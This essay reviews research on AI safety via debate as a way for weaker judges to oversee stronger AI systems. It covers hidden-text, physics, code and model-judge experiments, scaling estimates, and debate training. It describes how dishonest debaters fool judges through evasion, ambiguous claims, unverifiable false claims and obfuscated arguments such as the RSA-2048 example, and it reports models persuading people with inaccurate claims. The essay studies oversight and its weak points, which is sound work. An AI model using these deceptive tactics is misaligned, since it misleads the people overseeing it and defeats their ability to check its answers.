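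Hackenburg and colleagues think the models' advantage came mainly from the number of factual claims they could make. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when restricted. Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. People could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims, since the share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

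This is worrying for debate because a fluent liar can win people over with claims they cannot check. But the hidden-text experiments already limit speeches to a few hundred characters or about 150 words, which should remove much of the advantage of writing more. An opponent could also challenge false claims, though a slower debater might not have time to answer all of them. Nobody has tested whether equal word limits would protect an honest human debater against a lying model.

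### Unequal lawyers

Opposing lawyers in court are a much older example of unequal debaters. Michael and colleagues compare debate with adversarial litigation, in which each party's lawyer tries to win and a judge or jury decides. The usual argument for this system is that each lawyer has a reason to present evidence that the other would leave out.

Critics of the system have long complained about differences between lawyers. Michael and colleagues cite Frankel, who argued in 1977 that the outcome of a case depends partly on the lawyers' relative skill and repertoire of tricks. They also cite Findley, who wrote in 2011 that American prosecutors have systematic advantages over the defence, including more money for lawyers, help from the police and forensic laboratories, and access to the crime scene.

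Only some of these advantages create a skill gap. More money may buy a better lawyer or more time to prepare, but access to the crime scene gives one side information that the other lacks. Hidden-text debates avoid this problem by giving both debaters the whole story, so an honest debater might still lose to a more skilful opponent, but not because the opponent had read more of the story.

Findley also objects that lawyers can keep evidence secret before a trial to catch the other side unprepared. Similarly, debater B in the New York debates could introduce a new quote in the last speech before the judge ended the debate, leaving A no chance to reply. Either debater could be the honest one, so this advantage did not favour lies overall, but it could still cause errors in individual debates.

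Michael and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid differences between advocates by having the same model argue both sides. Courts cannot do this with lawyers. Using one model would give both sides the same knowledge and general ability, but the model might still not defend true and false answers equally well. Current training may make models better at telling the truth than at lying. Training that rewards them for winning from either side could reduce this difference, and judges would then lose some of the advantage they now get when models lie badly.

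The legal criticisms explain how unequal advocates might distort verdicts, but they do not measure how many verdicts are wrong as a result. Comparing the results of good and bad lawyers would not measure this either, because clients with more money or stronger cases may hire better lawyers, so their success could have other causes. Randomly assigning lawyers would solve that problem, but it would show only whether a better lawyer changes verdicts, since courts have no independent way to check who is guilty. If a better defence lawyer wins more acquittals, some of those clients may be innocent people whom a weaker lawyer would have failed, and others may be guilty.

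## Whether hidden information can stand in for superior ability

Debate helps people answer questions about a story they cannot read. Developers would like debate to help people judge AI systems that reason better than they do, but Michael and colleagues say it is "not entirely clear" how their result would carry over to differences in reasoning ability.

### From a missing story to missing ability

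Results from debates where the debaters have information hidden from the judge apply to debates where they have superior ability only if evidence that settles the question exists in a form short enough to show, the honest debater can find it, the judge can understand it, and the dishonest debater has no better strategy left to discover.

When a debate is about a story, an honest debater can usually find the evidence and explain it to the judge easily. The question writer took the answer from the text, so evidence for it is usually there. The debater can read the whole story in about half an hour and search it for the right passage. Some answers depend on several passages, as in the debate about "The Cool War", but a judge who reads English can follow them once someone explains who the characters are.

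A rough calculation shows how much depends on each premise. Suppose that decisive evidence exists for 90% of questions, that the honest debater finds it 90% of the time, that the judge understands it 90% of the time, and that the judge otherwise guesses. The judge then has good evidence in 0.9³, or about 73%, of debates, and is right in

0.73 + 0.27 / 2 ≈ 86%

of them. The inputs are invented, but the result is close to the 84% and 88% that human judges achieved with hidden texts. If the judge understood the evidence only half the time, accuracy would fall to 70%. A dishonest debater with a better strategy could push it lower still, because the judge would then pick the wrong answer instead of guessing.

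Michael and colleagues concede that such a strategy may exist. Their dishonest debaters may have failed to find it or given up too easily.

### Physics questions instead of stories

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how researchers at OpenAI had already tried to create an ability gap between people, in debates held in the second half of 2019. The researchers tried hidden texts but settled on *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the judge must decide what happens to the water level. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. The judge sees the whole question and lacks only the physics. The researchers chose these puzzles because judges found the concepts unfamiliar and confusing, and the team thought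 debate would have to overcome this problem.

They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They thought honesty should have a clear and systematic advantage, so beating a baseline was not enough. Their first debates, in which people wrote whatever they liked, did not work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

It was hard to get a clear answer from dishonest debaters. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question and asked a different one to regain control of the discussion.

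The researchers then structured the debates. Each debater made a few short claims and objected to the other's. The debate moved on to one disputed claim, then to a dispute within that claim, until the judge had a narrow question to decide. Dishonest debaters responded by making ambiguous statements early on and later claiming to have meant whatever suited them.

Barnes and colleagues countered this with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit. An AI system is easy to copy, but in a debate between people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could answer instead.

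Each time the rules changed, people found a new way to argue for a wrong answer. The New York experimenters settled their rules in pilots and then measured accuracy. They did not spend months trying to defeat those rules, so their results are only weak evidence of how persuasive the best argument for a wrong answer could be.

### An error that neither debater can find

The next strategy was to make an obfuscated argument, which is a long chain of steps with a small number of errors. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the errors are. Cross-examination did not stop this strategy, and *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano) offered no fix for it.

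The false total in the 2018 prime-counting example was not obfuscated, because Bob could always find the half of the range that Alice had miscounted.

Now suppose they argue about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is prime. Mathematicians know it is not, although nobody has published its factors. Some tests show that a number has factors without revealing them. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, one of which must be smaller than its square root.

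Alice says that the number is prime and offers two claims, in a slightly simplified version of an example by Barnes and Christiano:

1. It has no prime factor up to some large number *X*.
2. It has no prime factor between *X* and the square root.

If both claims were true, Alice would be right. Bob knows that one is false, but to say which, he would have to know roughly where the factor is. Alice doesn't know either, but she doesn't need to know in order to split each range in two again. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

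Suppose the judge can check 20 claims chosen at random. The chance of hitting the false one is 20 in 1,024, or about 2%. If the judge began by thinking it equally likely that the argument was sound or that it had exactly one flaw, then after 20 successful checks the probability that it is sound is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1,004 / 1,024) ≈ 0.505

The judge has learned almost nothing. Bob's failure to name the false claim does not help, because he could not have named it. But with a story, a capable opponent's silence is good evidence that no refuting passage exists, since the opponent could have looked for one.

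Debate has trouble with a long argument that a single mistake would ruin, but it can still test one that would survive a few mistakes. If Alice's conclusion could be wrong only when at least 100 of the 1,024 claims were false, 20 random checks would expose an error about 87% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano do not think the factoring example would fool anyone for long. Bob could explain that finding factors is extremely hard, so nobody should expect him to locate the flaw. They worried more about the physics arguments because those looked like honest ones. A dishonest debater builds such an argument by picking a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then arguing that the claim implies the answer. After repeating this step several times, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough false premises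 to support almost anything.

They believed they could do this for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of them had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater.

This also weakens the mathematical case for debate. The 2018 theorem that debate can reach PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can run only for polynomial time, a judge can trust conclusions only about problems in the class MA. Each of these problems has a complete proof short enough for the judge to check with the help of some random choices, so the debaters could give the judge that proof instead of debating.

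The physics debates are evidence that the strategy exists, but they don't measure how often it wins. Barnes and Christiano give no accuracy figures, and they had not systematically shown the arguments to other physicists, who might have spotted the errors.

In a debate about a story, a debater who doubts a claim can usually look it up, which limits how well obfuscation can work. Michael and colleagues accept that on harder questions both sides' arguments may become too complex for the judge to follow. They hope the judge would then report uncertainty rather than be confidently wrong, but the judges in their study were overconfident when they felt most sure.

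Theorists have since proposed new rules. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, has one debater split the problem into smaller claims and the other estimate how likely each is to be true, rather than having to point to the false one. The method excludes correct arguments whose conclusions change if the estimates are slightly off. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers another set of rules with worst-case guarantees. These are mathematical results about idealised debates, so experimenters still have to find out whether people can judge such debates.

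### People who cannot program judge debates about code

After the 2023 experiment, a New York University team that included several of the same researchers tried to create a large ability gap between human judges and debaters. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes how people with no programming experience saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. AI models argued for both outputs in debates, or for one of them in consultancies. Judges could see the whole program and search the web.

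The team ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. The first used easy programs and GPT-4-Turbo, and the second used harder programs and Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. The team then abandoned the project in that form because judges did too well in consultancy. If a single dishonest expert could rarely fool a layperson, the experiment had not reproduced the danger it was meant to study.

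On easy questions, the models argued poorly for wrong answers. One program counted the sentences beginning with the word "I" in a text. The input was "Hello world", so the correct answer was 0. A consultant assigned to defend the answer 1 appealed to the program's "abstract" and "metaphorical" logic, and the judge recognised this as evasion. Another judge worked through a program by hand. In one debate, a model admitted that its own answer was implausible.

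On harder questions, the models made too many mistakes whether they were defending correct or incorrect answers. One consultant insisted that 14 was less than 5. The experimenters gave the models a step-by-step record of what each program did, with a falsified version for the dishonest side, but the models still made obvious errors.

Some judges fell back on clues unrelated to code. One accepted a consultant's answer because the consultant gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question. The answer was right, but a consultant who lied consistently would have passed the same test.

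The experimenters did not count this result against debate, but it is not evidence for debate either, since accuracy means little when the liars are incompetent. They thought a valid test might be possible with models that had not been trained to be honest, or with models trained specifically to persuade. Models have improved greatly since then, so poor programming would no longer be the main obstacle, although a model might still be reluctant to lie.

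### Model judges with nothing hidden from them

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared gaps in information with gaps in ability, using language models as judges. Of their nine sets of questions, three came with an article that only the debaters could read. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic, science and images, and the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The debaters were played by Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models.

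The table shows how judges did after a debate, compared with answering alone and without the article. The last column covers only questions without images.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

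Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, the most informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from any debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro did face stronger debaters, but debate helped them little or not at all when no information was hidden from them.

Every judge did best when it could read the article. Even a weak model used the information better when it read it directly than when it got it through debaters. This suggests that much of debate's benefit in hidden-text experiments comes from giving the judge facts, which would not help a judge who already has the facts but cannot reason well enough to use them.

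The comparison may be somewhat unfair to debate. Developers had trained these models to answer questions, and probably not to judge debates, so they may have been worse at judging. The models are also all long out of date.

### As the judge falls further behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. They had models of different strengths judge one another's debates, mainly on questions about common misconceptions. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to success as a judge or as a debater.

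With a gap of 400 points, the lines predict success in 51.7% of cases. A judge who guessed would succeed in 50%.

Debate's predicted success rate was still far higher than those of the three other kinds of oversight in the study, which were between 9% and 14%. But an overseer in those other tests cannot succeed half the time by guessing. In one, for example, it has to find a fault that another model has hidden in a program. Debate's lead therefore comes mostly from giving the overseer only two answers to choose from.

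The prediction also allows for intermediate overseers, with a weak model supervising a slightly stronger one, which supervises the next. The calculation uses whichever number of steps works best. A single step was one of the options, so according to the same lines, a weak judge supervising the strongest debaters directly would do no better than 51.7%.

Stronger debaters did not make judges noticeably less accurate in these experiments. Engels and colleagues expected this, since the two debaters work against each other. Accuracy depended on the judge's own ability, so the pessimistic prediction results from weak judges rather than irresistible arguments. On one of the four question sets, however, even the judge's ability hardly mattered. The prediction is also extrapolated from models, so it doesn't show how accurate a human judge would be if the debaters were ahead by the same margin in ability.

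### How able the judge must be

Results with more recent models are more hopeful. The table lists the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested with nothing hidden from the judge, and shows the critic's effect on a combined score for recognising right and wrong answers. In the puzzles, the solver had to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids.

| Task | Debater and critic | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from adding a critic, in points |
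|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 15.7 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal write in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments, that debate helped when the judge was "above a capabilities threshold". This threshold can't be the share of problems the judge solves alone, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight and still gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B solved more than half of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. The tasks differ, but the Gemini result shows that a judge can benefit from a debate about a problem it can't solve.

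The judge does need to be able to check an objection. One programming task was to build a tree, a branching diagram, with *n* points and a given total *s*. To get the total, one counts the points in each point's branch, including the point itself, and adds up the counts. The proposed program rejected a total only if *s* was less than *n*. Judging alone, Qwen3.5-35B ran through the sample cases and accepted the program.

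The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. With three points, putting one at the top and two below it gives the smallest total, 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program would treat a total of 3 as possible. The judge worked through this case, which required only adding three numbers rather than writing a correct program, and changed its verdict.

In another task, the critic raised an equally simple objection, that the program failed when the input was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks in which the program handled 0 as a special case, but the program had no such case and would have printed 4. The evidence was short, the critic had found it and the judge could see it, so this debate failed only because the judge did not check properly.

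The idea of a threshold fits an earlier result. Elasky and Nakasako found no meaningful benefit from debate with two weaker pairings, GPT-5-mini judged by GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-8B judged by Qwen3-4B. But there are too few pairings to separate the judge's ability to check from other differences, such as the critic's lead over the judge in recognising wrong answers. In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems, on which debate helped two pairings. One of these, Qwen3.5-122B judged by Qwen3.5-35B, had already benefited on code.

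Code and puzzles also suit debate unusually well, because a single counterexample can show that an answer is wrong, just as a decisive quote can. There may be no equally short way to show that a research plan is flawed.

### Training with a weaker judge

All of these experiments used existing models without further training. Developers hope to train models through debate, which would reward dishonest debaters, as well as honest ones, for finding better strategies.

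In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported a Google experiment on mathematics problems in which a single model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them. Nothing was hidden from the judge, a smaller model that could solve about 67% of the test problems itself and did not change during training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
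| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with an answer key. The gain was only two points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, whereas without a critic it declined as training went on. This stability may matter more than the peak, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

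Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting the verdict to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge became unreliable much sooner when it had only a critique to read. Letting the first debater reply to the critique partly made up for this, and the trained model became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and no reply. This is some evidence that more debate can compensate for a less able judge, although Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies when they tested models without training them.

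In another test, which bears directly on whether a judge can understand good evidence, the researchers used the answer key to train the critic on its own. The critic learned to label solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct label. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to sway, or its verdicts too erratic, for the critic to learn from.

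These results come from models with a narrow gap in ability. The judge solved 67% of the problems and the trained model about 75%, and the two had similar designs and training. Kenton and colleagues warn that people overseeing a far more capable system might fail in quite different ways. Trained debaters can also learn to exploit a model judge's weaknesses, so the debater that wins in training doesn't always have the better argument.

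### Better debaters may explain better

Defenders of debate reply that a wider ability gap also helps the honest debater. A more capable honest debater should find better evidence, notice more errors and explain them more simply. Arnesen and colleagues expect judges to reach more accurate verdicts as debaters improve, as long as the debaters' skill at refuting arguments grows along with their skill at making them.

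The critic in the tree example turned a question about an unfamiliar algorithm into an easily checked sum, which is what defenders hope for. The hidden-text experiments also lend some support to this hope, since judges tended to be more accurate when both debaters were stronger.

The evidence is weaker when nothing is hidden. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, every model was more persuasive when it defended the correct answer. This advantage appeared to grow slightly with stronger debaters on hidden-text tasks, but showed no clear trend on the others. The comparison used only opening speeches from its five debaters, so it did not test whether stronger models are better at refuting each other.

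Elasky and colleagues cite an earlier study by Saunders and others in which larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. When both abilities improve, judges become more accurate only if the ability to criticise improves faster.

Greater ability alone would not remove the obfuscation problem, because writing an obfuscated argument takes far less ability than finding the flaw in it. A stronger Bob might be able to factor RSA-2048, but Alice could then choose a longer number, and it would take her almost no effort to split the range into more pieces.

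However, Bob may not have to find the flaw, because he can present a separate argument that the number has factors, using a test that shows this without revealing them. If that argument is short enough, the judge can check every step and ignore Alice's 1,024 claims. A more capable Bob might find a shorter argument or explain it better, and this is the strongest reason to expect that debate could work across an ability gap.

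The honest debater needs an argument that a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano doubt that one always exists, because experts often rely on intuitions from long experience that they cannot turn into checkable steps. The honest debater also needs enough space to explain the argument, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the word limits in their 2026 training runs can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.
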